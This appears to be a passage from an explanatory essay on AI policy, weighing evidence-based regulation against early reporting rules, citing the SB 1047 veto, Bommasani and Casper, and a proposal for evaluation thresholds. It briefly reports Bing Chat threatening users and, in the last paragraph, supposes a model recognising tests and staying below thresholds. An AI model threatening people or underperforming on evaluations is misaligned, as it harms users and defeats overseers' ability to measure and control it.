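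Some people worry more about acting too early. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill called SB 1047 in September 2024, saying that regulation had to be based on empirical evidence. That year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal policy". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains why the harm from a premature rule is easy to overlook. Compliance may favour large companies over start-ups, and nobody can count the innovations never pursued. But it also argues that preparing early has little downside, because trained staff and better tests are useful even if transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2050.

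Casper and colleagues reply that companies control much of the evidence, so demanding more of it can reward them for secrecy. Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, and the company never published a report explaining why. Lawyers advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies delayed regulation for years by saying the science was unsettled. S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

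The tobacco comparison shows that an industry can abuse a demand for evidence, but it doesn't show that the demand is wrong for AI. By the mid-1960s, researchers had strong statistical evidence that smoking killed people, but nobody has comparable evidence about AI takeover. Casper and colleagues also note that five of Bommasani's group had company ties that their article didn't list. That is a reason to read the article carefully, but its argument could still be right.

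Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to separate rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban on some kind of AI system, but it is a reason to adopt reporting rules sooner, because the reports would supply the missing evidence. They list 15 measures of this kind, including registering models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and documenting compute. When they compared seven governments in February 2025, only the European Union had even a partial requirement to document compute.

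Reporting rules also burden companies, and the burden would be heavier for a small company than a large one. A rule that covered only the few frontier developers would avoid most of that problem. Casper and colleagues concede that reports may lead to stricter rules later, but argue that this would happen only if the contents persuaded lawmakers.

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Newsom requested *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), and Bommasani was one of its lead writers. The report counts predictions, simulations and the history of other technologies as evidence, alongside observed harm. It also supports outside evaluations, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful incidents. The remaining disagreement is mostly about costly limits on AI development.

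Gan's model suggests that a commitment to a constant safety share need not wait for evidence of how well safety research works. Among the constant-share plans Gan tested, choosing the share before knowing this was nearly as good as choosing it afterward, unless the safety work also advanced capability. Like Gan's other results, this result assumes that safety research works.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes that governments decide in advance what evidence would trigger stricter limits. They would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move resources to other work, such as serving customers. Sceptics would not have to accept limits until the evidence appeared, and pessimists would know that limits would follow if it did. The two sides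 would still have to agree on the thresholds, and a model that recognised the tests could stay below them. Someone other than the developer would also have to run the tests, because a company that could lose compute by crossing a threshold has little reason to look for evidence that it has done so.
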